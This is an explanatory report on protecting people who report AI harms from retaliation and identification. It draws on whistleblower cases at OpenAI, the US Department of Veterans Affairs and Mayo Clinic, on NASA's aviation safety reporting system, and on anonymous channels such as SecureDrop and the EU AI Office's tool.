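# Protecting people who report AI harms from retaliation and identification

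## Who reports AI harms and what they risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) incident reporting means telling someone with the power to act that an AI system caused harm or could have. Aviation and medicine have run similar reporting schemes for decades. Such schemes work only if people who saw something go wrong are willing to describe it, and they can lose a job or money by doing so, or have something private exposed. A measure that protects them from punishment may not protect them from exposure, and vice versa.

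A reporter here is anyone, other than a journalist, who tells a company, a regulator, a database or the public about an AI harm or hazard. A whistleblower is a reporter who works or worked for the organisation concerned.

### Reporters and recipients

Employees of the company that builds or uses an AI system usually know the most about it. They read test results before release and hear internal objections that the company never makes public. They are also the easiest to retaliate against, because the organisation they report on pays them, writes their references and, in AI companies, often holds part of their pay in shares.

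Contractors and data workers (people who label training data, rate a model's answers or screen disturbing material) tend to see less of a company's work than employees do. A company can get rid of them by letting a contract lapse, which leaves them little to challenge, and laws written for employees may not cover them. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) praise a June 2026 US Senate amendment in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, partly because it would also protect contractors.

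Outside researchers test products without working for the maker. The maker can't fire them, but it can close their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms of use. Researchers also have reason to be careful if they may later want jobs or data from the same few companies. Users and victims, such as people misled by a chatbot or refused a benefit by an automated system, often have no job at stake. But describing the harm may mean disclosing an illness, a debt or a private conversation, so exposure can be the only harm they risk by reporting.

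Who receives a report affects both what can be done about the harm and what the reporter risks. Most employees first report to their employer, through a supervisor, the legal department or human resources. The employer can fix the fault fastest, but it is also the party with a motive to punish the reporter. A regulator can demand documents and impose penalties, but only within its remit. An incident database collects reports from many places so that others can learn from them, but the employer can also read anything it publishes.

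Reports of AI harms are most public when they go to the press or lawmakers. In *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, Hogan (2026) reported warnings from employees at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) that an automated tool for speeding up claims makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits. BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) covered US lawmakers' calls for new rules after a researcher at the AI company Anthropic spoke publicly about his fear that the technology would escape human control.

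### Retaliation needs a suspect

Retaliation is harm done to someone because they made a report, such as dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit or exclusion from their field. Identification is the discovery of who made the report. Identification can lead to retaliation because an employer that wants to punish the person who reported needs to know who they are.

Retaliation and identification can each happen without the other. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly accused it and its competitor OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He then confirmed that he would testify at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October. The Council's Speaker, Julie Menin, had urged AI whistleblowers to appear. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) names him throughout and mentions no reprisal. Because he had resigned before he spoke, Anthropic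 could no longer dismiss him.

Retaliation can also harm people who reported nothing, which is worse. An employer may punish the wrong person or, if it can't decide between three suspects, make life difficult for all three.

People who want to protect their identity can report anonymously, so that the recipient doesn't know who they are, or confidentially, so that the recipient knows but promises not to tell. Anonymous reporters don't have to trust the recipient's discretion, but the recipient may be unable to ask follow-up questions or check that the reporter was in a position to know. Confidential reporting allows both, but it means that another person or office could leak the name or be ordered by a court to disclose it.

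Neither option controls what the details in a report reveal about who made it. The anonymity set is the group of people who could have made the report, given the available evidence. If 40 people at a hospital work with an AI scheduling tool, and the evidence shows only that one of them reported it, the anonymity set is those 40 people.

- An unsigned report states that the tool makes mistakes. Any of the 40 could have written it.
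- The report adds that the error rate doubled after an update in March. That figure appears only in a spreadsheet that eight of them can open, so the set falls to eight.
- The report also repeats a remark from a meeting. Only two of the eight were in the room.

If nothing else separates the candidates, narrowing the pool from 40 people to 8 to 2 raises the probability that any one of them is the reporter from 2.5% to 12.5% to 50%, even though no name has appeared. In practice, suspicion is uneven. If one of the last two had already complained about the tool over lunch, a manager would suspect that person more.

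The details that narrow down who the reporter could be are also the ones an investigator would most want. The recipient of a confidential report can at least ask the reporter which details are dangerous and leave those out, while the recipient of an anonymous report has to guess which they are.

### Three reporters whose employers knew them

In three American cases that have shaped the discussion, the people who reported harms could hardly have stayed anonymous. Each had dealt openly with their employer, and two had jobs that included finding faults.

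Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, left the company in 2024. According to Sayidali and colleagues, he could keep nearly $2 million in vested equity (shares he had already earned) only by signing a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company, and so giving up his freedom to warn the public about the technology. He refused to sign. OpenAI backed down after media coverage, so no court had to decide whether the company could have held him to that choice. Sayidali and colleagues are arguing for new legislation and tell the story from the departing employee's side. A company that holds a former employee's money can continue to punish speech after the employment has ended, when dismissal is no longer possible.

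In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They also objected that ordinary whistleblower statutes protect people who report violations of the law, while much of what they feared was not illegal. An employee who correctly warns that a lawful product is dangerous can therefore have no protection.

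**The VA fellow** lost his post over a tool that the department later withdrew. He was a Presidential Innovation Fellow, a technologist brought into a US government agency for a limited time, and he joined the VA in October 2020 to help shorten the wait for decisions on disability benefits. The department was relying on an AI tool, the Claims Attribute Application Programming Interface (CAAPI), which it expected to cut three to five days from each decision and save $1.5 million in labour costs.

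Santiago (2026), in *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool*, reports that the fellow tested CAAPI, found that it "was giving wrong predictions", and told his supervisor in March 2021. He then analysed 716,000 claims and calculated that the tool was slowing decisions by five days on average, and by nine weeks for complicated claims. He published a blog post about the problems in April, with the VA's approval. The department deployed a repackaged version that used the same classifier, and in May he took the matter to the chief technology officer. In July the VA withdrew the tool, saying that the model "likely does not reduce Veteran benefit decision wait times". The day before, the chief technology officer had recommended ending the fellow's contract. The VA removed him on 7 July 2021 with a performance rating of "Fully Successful".

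The department ended up close to his view of the tool, but nobody has ruled on his removal. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, dismissed his case without considering its substance. On 22 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit reversed that dismissal. It found his disclosures "detailed and facially well-supported", and plausible that using an unmodified tool on live claims, in a department that handles more than 1.5 million a year, was an error serious enough to count as gross mismanagement. The ruling gives the board jurisdiction but does not establish that the VA removed him because he spoke up.

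Santiago reports no explanation from the VA for the removal. The good rating makes poor performance an unlikely reason, but contracts end for other reasons too. A concurring opinion warned against reading the ruling as discouraging experiments with the claims backlog, but added that the VA "appears to have been unresponsive to reasonable attempts" to raise concerns. It took him more than five years to establish that the board had to hear his case.

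**Traci Tamiko Eto** sued Mayo Clinic, a large hospital system in Minnesota, on 6 July 2026. Mayo had hired her in December 2023 as director of research operations to bring its research into line with federal standards for AI. *AI expert alleges Mayo Clinic fired her over compliance complaints* (Romero, 2026) summarises her complaint in detail. The complaint is mostly about skipped reviews. US rules require an institutional review board, a committee that vets research on people, to examine studies like those she oversaw. Eto alleges that her supervisor and the board's senior chair pushed to rush or bypass this review.

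One of her objections was to how Mayo removed identifying details from patient data. In the filing, as described in MPR News's *Lawsuit alleges Mayo Clinic cuts corners with AI* (2026), she alleges that her supervisor did not dispute the substance of the objection but said another review would slow research and make Mayo lose its competitive advantage. She also alleges that the team behind a digital assistant called MAYA deleted unfavourable results to hide a 67% error rate, and that ten separate whistleblower reports described similar concerns about the project.

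Eto says the retaliation began in February 2025, when she reported to Mayo's legal department. She says managers dropped her from leadership meetings within days, and an engineering director warned her of "marching orders" to get rid of her. In March she received a $7,000 raise and a note of thanks. She alleges that soon afterwards Mayo called her a poor "cultural fit" and told her to resign or face consequences in her personnel file. Romero adds that human resources reviewed the corrective plan that followed and found no breach of policy. Eto calls the review cursory.

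According to her timeline in MedCity News (2026), she was demoted in July 2025 and then took medical leave, during which Mayo eliminated her job in a reduction that she alleges affected nobody else. She applied for 15 internal posts, got one interview, and was terminated on 1 December 2025. She also alleges that Mayo keeps a "ghost file" system that marks people like her as ineligible for rehire. If that is true, the punishment also hurts her prospects with other employers.

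Mayo "categorically denies" the allegations, according to MPR News in *‘If you’re not first, you’re last’* (2026), and in late July it filed a 33-page memorandum disputing them, especially the claim that discrimination led to her termination. Paubox, a company that sells data-security products to health-care providers, cites the local *Post Bulletin* in reporting that Mayo asked the court to dismiss the case. No court had ruled on any of the claims when Romero wrote, two days after the filing.

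The March raise that Eto cites makes a sudden performance problem hard to believe, but it also fits awkwardly with a campaign to remove her that, by her own account, had begun in February. The ten other reports she cites, if they exist as described, are relevant to whether MAYA had a problem, not to why she lost her job. They also matter for anonymity, because with that many reports, an unsigned complaint about MAYA could have come from any of several people. But an unsigned complaint from her department about the handling of patient data would have pointed to Eto, who was the head of AI compliance and had been raising that issue with her supervisor.

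The VA and Mayo disputes are both about the employer's motive, which is where an employer has the most room to answer. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. As Sayidali and colleagues recount, the company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. That October, in a post on X quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers for breaching its policies on sensitive information. Outsiders can rarely tell whether an employer's stated reason is genuine or a pretext, and colleagues deciding whether to report have to guess too.

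### Four answers and what divides them

There are four main ways to protect people who report AI harms. A trusted intermediary can take a confidential report, remove details that could identify someone and pass on the substance. Anonymous channels hide the reporter's name from everyone, and some, called information escrows, hold a report until a set condition is met, such as a second report about the same matter. Legal rights forbid retaliation by an employer that may know the reporter's name, provided that the report is a protected disclosure, which depends on its content, its recipient and the position of the person making it. Garbling gives reporters deniability by deliberately recording some false complaints at random, so that a recorded complaint doesn't prove that the person actually complained.

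The choice among them depends largely on facts. Concealing a reporter's identity matters much more if legal protection seldom prevents punishment, or arrives after five years of litigation. But it only helps if the identity stays concealed, and the hospital example suggests that very little detail is needed to find a reporter. It may also make a report less useful if investigators can't question its author or if someone has cut revealing details. The people who run an incident database also have to decide how much to publish, given that the reporter's employer is among its readers.

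## Confidential reporting to a trusted intermediary

A trusted intermediary can promise to keep a reporter's name secret, and can also destroy its record of the name once its staff have asked the reporter what they need to know. People trust an intermediary more readily if it has no power to punish anyone itself. The best-known example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the American space agency NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator.

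Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics write to ASRS about near misses, confusing charts and their own mistakes. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), they have sent more than 2.3 million reports since April 1976 and now generally send over 10,000 a month, though they sent only 8,846 in February 2026. An analyst can call any of them to ask what happened next without the regulator learning who was called.

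### One report's path through NASA

Suppose a first officer mishears a clearance and descends below her assigned altitude, with no harm done. She reports it on a form, either online or on paper. The identification strip at the top has spaces for her name, address and phone numbers and for the date and type of event. She writes her account below it.

Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Most analysts are retired or active aviation professionals, and NASA bars them from holding ongoing jobs with the FAA or an airline. They check for accidents and crimes, which they handle separately, and for hazards that need an urgent warning. If two people have reported the same event, the analysts combine their accounts into one record.

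If something is unclear, an analyst may phone the first officer. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), a law-journal history of the scheme's first years, cites figures from 1979 showing that about 16% of reports needed a call and that analysts reached about 70% of those reporters. Roughly one report in nine therefore led to a conversation.

NASA then posts the strip back to her and keeps no copy. An analyst deletes names and companies from the text by hand and makes dates and times vaguer. *Safety through confidentiality*, published by the American pilots' association AOPA, notes that airports become "ZZZ". The analysts code the reports they select for the public database, and NASA destroys the originals. After that, NASA can't reveal who she is, but it also can't phone her if a similar report arrives two months later.

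ASRS has no authority to order repairs, so it sends an alert, without identifying details, to whoever can make them. In 2023 it told the FAA that two charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern, and the FAA agreed to correct them. After another alert that year, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X on the pavement and move it closer to the runway edge. Recipients of such alerts have little reason to look for the person who reported the problem. NASA issued 36 alerts in February 2026, about one for every 250 reports it received that month.

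### Limited immunity and its conditions

Secrecy alone would not protect the first officer, because a controller may have seen her descend and told the FAA. ASRS therefore adds limited immunity, a promise not to impose certain penalties on people who report. The terms now in force are in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The FAA can still investigate and find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

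- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not show that she was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of aviation law in an enforcement action during the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip is her proof that she filed a report. She needs to show it only if the FAA has already learned of the violation from someone else, so claiming immunity does not identify her.

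The FAA also promises not to use ASRS reports, or information derived from them, in enforcement. The promise does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA sends reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates them, and reports of crimes to the Justice Department. It copies the FAA on both and leaves the reporter's name on them. The exclusion prevents people from gaining immunity for crimes such as smuggling by reporting them, but it also removes confidentiality in the most serious cases.

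### Why pilots would not write to the regulator

The scheme began after TWA Flight 514 crashed on 1 December 1974. Its crew misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

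The FAA first tried to collect such reports itself. Under its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), a report within five days protected everyone involved from discipline, except in cases such as accidents, crimes and gross negligence. Anonymity was weaker, because reporters had to request it in writing, got it only as far as the law allowed, and sent the form with their name and signature to the FAA.

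Most aviation organisations opposed the programme. According to Eisenbraun, they believed the FAA had manipulated or left out data from an earlier study of near collisions. The FAA then turned to NASA, a research agency with no enforcement role and an interest in data on human error. *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, an early account of the scheme, records 1,464 reports in its first quarter. Eisenbraun writes that the number of reports had risen roughly tenfold. The immunity was much the same before and after NASA took over, which suggests that changing who received the reports mattered a great deal. But pilots' and controllers' organisations had also begun urging their members to take part, so NASA's role can't explain the whole increase.

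Immunity mattered too. Between 1968 and 1971 the FAA had run a scheme that gave immunity to people who reported near misses. It withdrew the immunity after about a year, and reports then fell so sharply that it abandoned the scheme.

In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to end immunity under the Aviation Safety Reporting System while keeping reporters' names secret. He complained that immunity had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the FAA completed 324. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Congressman John Burton replied that about 28% of the halted cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA in time whether a report existed, and he blamed the FAA's equipment or procedures for another 40%.

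They compromised, and immunity now covers only a person who files a report and can prove it. The change also means the FAA no longer needs to ask NASA whether anyone has reported a particular incident, which used to reveal a little information. Annual intake is now many times what it was in 1979, although supporters of the old rules had feared that people would stop reporting. Some of that growth comes from airlines, which can now forward copies of reports from their own internal schemes, so it doesn't clearly show how much immunity reporters need.

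### The European Union makes reporting a duty

While ASRS restrains the regulator, EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, also restrains employers. It requires pilots, mechanics, controllers and other listed staff to report specified types of dangerous event within 72 hours, normally to their own employer. The employer then has another 72 hours to tell the national aviation authority. Staff can also report other hazards voluntarily.

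Under the regulation, these reports are for preventing accidents, and authorities and companies may not use them to assign blame. National databases may not contain personal details. Within a company, only staff who strictly need a name for the investigation may see it. Subject to criminal law, member states may not start proceedings over an unintended breach they learned of only because someone reported it.

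Employers may not penalise staff on the basis of a report, whether they wrote it or are mentioned in it. The exceptions are wilful misconduct and severe disregard of an obvious risk. Each country must designate a body to which employees can complain if they suffer reprisals.

A duty to report gives employees some protection, because a mechanic who has to file can tell annoyed colleagues that the law required it, while a volunteer has to justify the decision to report. But the employer usually receives the report first and knows who sent it, so the mechanic depends on the national body to enforce the ban on reprisals. NASA's scheme depends less on enforcement because it keeps the reporter's name from the regulator.

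### Proposals for an AI hub

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), by Dixon and Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a national framework for the United States. The framework would require companies to report certain incidents, encourage individuals and groups to report others, and let the public submit its own reports. An independent agency would investigate the significant cases. Dixon and Frase argue that voluntary reporting alone is too patchy, because in health care it missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare.

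*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, stays closer to the aviation model. It calls on Congress to create a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), at a cost of $10–25 million a year. Reporters could choose to disclose their names only to the hub's staff. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, which Robusto wrote for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes much the same case. He argues that people would trust NIST because it does not regulate and has good relations with industry, including through a consortium of nearly 300 companies and other members.

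Those relations might reassure a company deciding whether to admit a failure but worry an employee who wants to report that company.

Unlike ASRS, the hub that Croxton and colleagues propose would let its staff follow up credible threats and share reports with other agencies, possibly including the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court. That could help an employee who wants a dangerous practice stopped, but it would also give the company a stronger motive to find out who reported it. Croxton and colleagues accept that confidentiality would not be enough and also call for a legal ban on retaliation.

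Two bills on AI incident databases were before Congress in 2024, but neither became law. The Secure AI Act would have set up a public database of AI safety and security incidents. A narrower bill, which cleared a House committee that September, would only have ordered a report on creating a database. Wei and Heim (2025) found in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that by July 2025 only China and the European Union had adopted mandatory incident reporting for such systems. No US federal hub like NASA's appears to have opened by late 2026.

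Governments have instead mostly placed duties on companies. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must also accept reports from the public. In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) explains that later amendments postponed the main requirements for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Neither law creates an independent body that takes an employee's name, questions them and then destroys the record of their name.

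### Reporting a mistake and reporting an employer

NASA's own description of ASRS limits the analogy. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021), which the ASRS director prepared for an audience interested in applying the model elsewhere, lists "A Whistleblowing System" among the things ASRS is not. ASRS exists to explain why something went wrong and does not hold anyone to account.

The usual contrast between pilots who confess their own errors and AI employees who accuse their employers is a little too neat. Bond claimed in 1979 that observers or third parties had reported six out of ten incidents involving human error, so a good deal of early aviation reporting was about somebody else. The more important difference is who could punish the reporter. Pilots and controllers feared the FAA, which agreed to hold back from punishing them. An AI employee usually has no licence for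 a regulator to suspend, and fears a company that has agreed to nothing. A waiver of government penalties would have been useless to the technologist whom the Department of Veterans Affairs removed after he criticised its claims tool.

One response is to make employers part of the agreement. Many US airlines run their own reporting programmes under agreements with the pilots' union and the FAA. NASA also operates a close-call reporting system for railways, and participating companies promise not to discipline staff over the events it covers. An AI company could sign a similar promise, but it would give up much more by protecting an engineer who says that managers buried a test result than by forgiving one who released the wrong version of a model. Most AI staff also have no union to negotiate on their behalf.

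NASA's paper *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* warns that in company-run programmes, worries about liability can distort the company's investigation and staff may hold back. The company may also be tempted to suppress findings that make it look bad.

A company can also report to a hub. An AI developer that discloses its own near miss is in roughly the pilot's position, because the government can promise not to use the admission against it. US aviation has continued to extend that kind of protection. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA issued an order in October 2026 covering certain safety information that industry groups share voluntarily. This protects the developer, but an employee who thinks the developer's account is false still needs another place to report.

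Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for separate purposes. Few reporting systems succeed at both collecting lessons and holding companies responsible, they observe, because the prospect of fines discourages people from reporting candidly. Their study excludes whistleblowing, but under their approach, an ASRS-style hub would take honest mistakes and near misses, and another office would take allegations of misconduct. However, a reporter may not know which kind of problem they have found. An engineer might notice a missing safety test without knowing whether somebody forgot it or a manager cancelled it.

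ASRS's exclusions would also be hard to copy. If an AI hub adopted them, an employee who reported that a chatbot had contributed to a death, or that a company had committed fraud, could be named in a government referral. The hub that Croxton and colleagues describe would accept reports of confirmed harms as well as hazards, so it would need a different rule for the worst cases.

There are also few frontier AI companies, and they know their own products well. In aviation, a report of a problem at Airport ZZZ could have come from any of thousands of flight crews. Aviation organisations agreed to support ASRS only after the FAA had removed airlines' names and aircraft models from the database. Suppose an AI hub did the same and published the statement "A developer cut short its biological-weapons tests before a release." Outsiders might not know which of five companies it meant, but managers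 at that company would know at once and could start listing the people who had seen the test schedule.

The hub could leave the report unpublished and put the same question about testing to all five developers, so that the letter would not single out the reporter's company. That would protect a reporter whose company had several reasons to expect the question, but it would offer less protection if only three people knew about the decision. The company might also answer that its tests were adequate. ASRS rarely has this problem, because the airport or chart office that receives its alert is usually not the reporter's employer.

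### Subpoenas, leaks and budgets

NASA's best defence against a subpoena (a legal demand for documents or testimony) is to have nothing left to hand over. Its other protections are narrower. A federal regulation stops the FAA from using ASRS reports in enforcement, but it does not bind an employer suing a former employee. The FAA's waiver of penalties is in an advisory circular that, by its own terms, lacks the force of law.

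An AI hub would find it harder to destroy names quickly, because checking a claim about a model's dangerous capabilities could take months and staff may need to question the reporter again. During that time, a court might order the hub to identify the reporter. Robusto proposes creating the hub by statute, with strict guarantees of confidentiality and cybersecurity. Congress could write strong protections, but it would have to decide whether they apply when prosecutors want the name. Until it does, staff could reduce the risk by asking their questions early and setting a date for destroying the contact details.

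The FAA says that nobody has breached ASRS's confidentiality under NASA's management. The FAA is not an independent source, since it runs the scheme with NASA, and a quiet leak might never be discovered. But pilots' and controllers' organisations have watched the scheme closely for 50 years and would have had good reason to publicise a breach. An AI hub might be a more attractive target, since its files could describe unreleased models and unfixed weaknesses. Pustozerova and colleagues consulted 23 experts about reporting security failures in AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Their concerns included data leaking from the reports and attacks on the reporting system.

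An intermediary can also lose its independence without a breach of confidentiality, and one that relies on annual budgets can close however well it keeps secrets. The FAA pays for most of ASRS, and Hooey notes that the agencies renew their agreements every five years. NASA Watch's *Is NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Doomed* took an official notice as a sign that the US government's cost-cutters were considering closing the scheme. NASA replied that the notice was a routine renewal of paperwork, and the scheme stayed open.

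In 1979, Bond backed down after a congressional subcommittee demanded evidence and the organisations representing pilots, controllers and aircraft owners objected. NASA credits much of ASRS's acceptance to an advisory committee made up of members of the aviation community. An AI hub could set up a similar committee, but if companies filled most of the seats, it would represent the people employees most want to avoid.

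Confidentiality can also shelter the intermediary from criticism. An opinion piece in FlightGlobal attacked NASA for holding back the results of a confidential survey of flight crews, a separate project from ASRS, while it reviewed what it could legally release. The writer wanted to know why crews were under-reporting incidents and whether they feared punishment by their employers. NASA had promised the crews confidentiality and had good reason to be careful, but outsiders couldn't tell how much of the delay was to protect them.

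## Anonymous channels and reports held until others come forward

Leaks, court orders and hacks can expose the name behind a report only if someone collected that name. *Designing the next generation of SecureDrop* (2025) makes this argument about journalists and their sources: if journalists don't know who you are, "they can't reveal who you are".

Anonymity also helps people who can't judge whether a recipient deserves their trust. The FAA can cite 50 years without a known breach at NASA's aviation scheme, but a new AI hub would have no such record. Starting out anonymous also leaves reporters free to change their minds, because, as the *Threat model* for the free reporting software GlobaLeaks points out, they can give their names later but can't take them back once given.

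It is hard to say how many people want to report anonymously. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found that only 13% of the whistleblowers they studied had done so. But they drew their cases from lists of famous whistleblowers, who are less likely to be anonymous, so they warn that the true share is probably different. They recommend that a future AI whistleblower office accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform.

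### Submitting a report through Tor

When someone submits a report through an ordinary web form, the website usually records their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, and whoever runs their network can see which site they visited. SecureDrop, free software that news organisations install on their own servers, removes most of these traces. It accepts submissions only through Tor, a network that relays traffic through several computers so that none of them has both the sender's address and the destination's.

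SecureDrop's *How To Submit* takes the reporter through the first steps, and the newsroom does the rest:

1. The reporter opens Tor Browser and enters the newsroom's address, which works only inside Tor.
2. The site generates a random codename for the reporter to memorise. It doesn't ask for a name, an email address or a phone number.
3. The reporter types a message or uploads a file of up to 500 MB, and the server encrypts it.
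4. A journalist downloads and decrypts the submission on a dedicated workstation, and can leave a reply.
5. The reporter logs in again with the codename, reads the reply and answers any questions.

In NASA's scheme, analysts can't ask the person who filed a report anything once they have mailed back the identification strip. With a codename, a journalist can still send the source a question months later, but the source has to log in to see it and may never do so.

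The newsroom learns little beyond what the source writes or uploads. According to SecureDrop, the server records no IP addresses or details of the source's computer, and it keeps only the date and time of each source's latest message. The server must be on the newsroom's premises, so investigators who want its contents have to serve an order on the newsroom, which can fight it, and can't quietly get the records from an email provider. Columbia Journalism School's *Guide to SecureDrop* explains that this matters because prosecutors don't need a journalist to testify when digital traces already identify the source, so refusing on principle achieves nothing.

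A hacker who took over a SecureDrop server could read documents and messages but still couldn't learn where they came from, according to The Intercept, a news organisation that uses the system. SecureDrop's *Threat Model*, written for an early version of the software, adds that the hacker could see codenames as people log in. Anyone with a person's codename can pose as that person and read any replies they haven't deleted, so people are instructed to destroy any written copy of the codename.

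Most of the remaining danger is at the reporter's end. SecureDrop's *Before you submit* warns people not to use their employer's network, their employer's hardware or their home connection. For the most sensitive disclosures, it recommends using a new computer, bought with cash, in a busy café that the reporter doesn't normally visit. Tor hides what someone is doing, but whoever monitors the network can still tell that they are using Tor. If eight people can open the spreadsheet behind a leaked figure, and one of them connected to Tor from the office the day before the story appeared, the company could identify a likely source without reading the message.

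That is a lot of technical care to expect from an engineer who is worried about a test result and has never done this before. GlobaLeaks, which companies and activist groups use as well as newsrooms, can be easier because the organisation running it can either require Tor or let people use an ordinary browser. GlobaLeaks calls the second option confidential, not anonymous, because other parties may log the reporter's IP address. Reporters get a random 16-digit receipt instead of a codename, as GlobaLeaks' *Application security* describes.

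Files can also identify people. GlobaLeaks does not strip hidden data from uploads by default, because an investigator may need it as evidence, so a document can arrive with its author's name still embedded. Its developers admit that they can't protect someone who submits a file that only that person owned or had recently opened, and no other channel can either. The reporter can describe the file instead of sending it, but then the recipient has less to check, and the reporter's writing style could still identify them.

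### Tips filed by a lawyer

A lawyer can put their own name on a report and keep the reporter's out of it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their tips. Anonymous tipsters can qualify for this reward only if a lawyer represents them, according to the SEC's *Information About Submitting a Whistleblower Tip* (2024).

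The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for submitting original information* (2024) sets out how to report anonymously to the SEC through a lawyer. The reporter fills in the SEC's form, signs it under penalty of perjury and gives it to the lawyer. The lawyer verifies the reporter's identity, checks the form and submits the information. The lawyer keeps the signed original, but if the SEC suspects that the reporter knowingly lied, it can demand the form, and the lawyer must hand it over within seven days. The reporter has to agree to this in advance and can't withdraw the agreement.

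Reporters also lose their anonymity with the SEC if they claim an award, which is available when penalties exceed $1 million. The employer still learns nothing from the filing itself. The lawyer knows the reporter's name throughout, and the SEC learns it only after a demand or an award claim.

Reporting through a lawyer is weaker than using Tor if the only aim is to hide the reporter's identity from everyone, because the lawyer learns it. But the lawyer can confirm that the reporter is an employee in a position to know, ask which details only two people could have supplied, and remove those details before the SEC sees them. Clients also have more reason to be candid, since lawyers have a professional duty to keep their secrets.

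The scheme's main limit for AI workers is that it covers only securities violations. An employee could report that a company told investors a model had passed safety tests it had failed, but the SEC would have no grounds to act on a report that a model was dangerous if the company had described it honestly.

### Company hotlines

Many employers pay an outside firm to run a telephone line or web form for complaints. The firm takes the report, gives the reporter a case number or password, and passes the text to the employer without the phone number or IP address. The employer's investigators can then send questions through the firm. Someone who hacked or subpoenaed the employer would find only the report, but doing the same to the firm might turn up technical records, depending on what it keeps.

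The people who read an anonymous report work at the company, so they can use its details to narrow down who wrote it. A newspaper or a regulator would need help to make the same guess.

### What AI workers can use in late 2026

The New York attorney general's portal is the closest thing AI workers have to a SecureDrop run by a prosecutor. Orrick's *New York launches online whistleblower submission system* (2019) dates the portal to October 2019, when the office called itself the first US government agency to offer untraceable two-way communication of this kind. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *New York Attorney General's Office Launches First-in-Nation Whistleblower Portal*, users at launch had to download Tor and received a unique code for each complaint.

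In September 2026 the attorney general, Letitia James, asked AI workers to use it. According to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), she wants to hear from anyone with inside knowledge of conduct in AI development that may break state or federal law. In *Here's What My Office Did This Week*, James (2026) announced in November that she had created a unit for AI safety and enforcement. From 1 January 2027 the state's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish their safety measures and report incidents quickly, and she will be able to take them to court if they don't. A worker who reports something dangerous but lawful may still get no further with her office than with the SEC.

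The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces rules for general-purpose AI, has had an anonymous channel since the end of November 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox where people can anonymously submit documents in any EU language, follow the progress of their report and answer questions. Opening it in an ordinary browser at work still leaves a record on the employer's network. The tool is for people with a professional connection to an AI provider. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors and shareholders among them.

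Users and victims have to use a separate tool, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which requires a name and contact details. That will put off anyone whose main fear is being identified.

Among the companies, OpenAI has published the most. It opened its anonymous Integrity Line in April 2024, and its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, sets out the current rules. The company promises that it has "no way to access the metadata to determine your identity" and says it can exchange messages with reporters who stay anonymous. It aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and normally to send an update within 30 calendar days of the report. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, had sent OpenAI detailed criticism of the previous version. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the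 new one the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company.

The promise about metadata is useful, but metadata is only one way to identify a reporter. OpenAI's compliance team reviews safety concerns with "relevant subject matter experts", and in a specialised field those experts may well be the reporter's colleagues. The company also warns that it may be unable to investigate a misconduct report that is too vague, which pushes people to add the details most likely to identify them.

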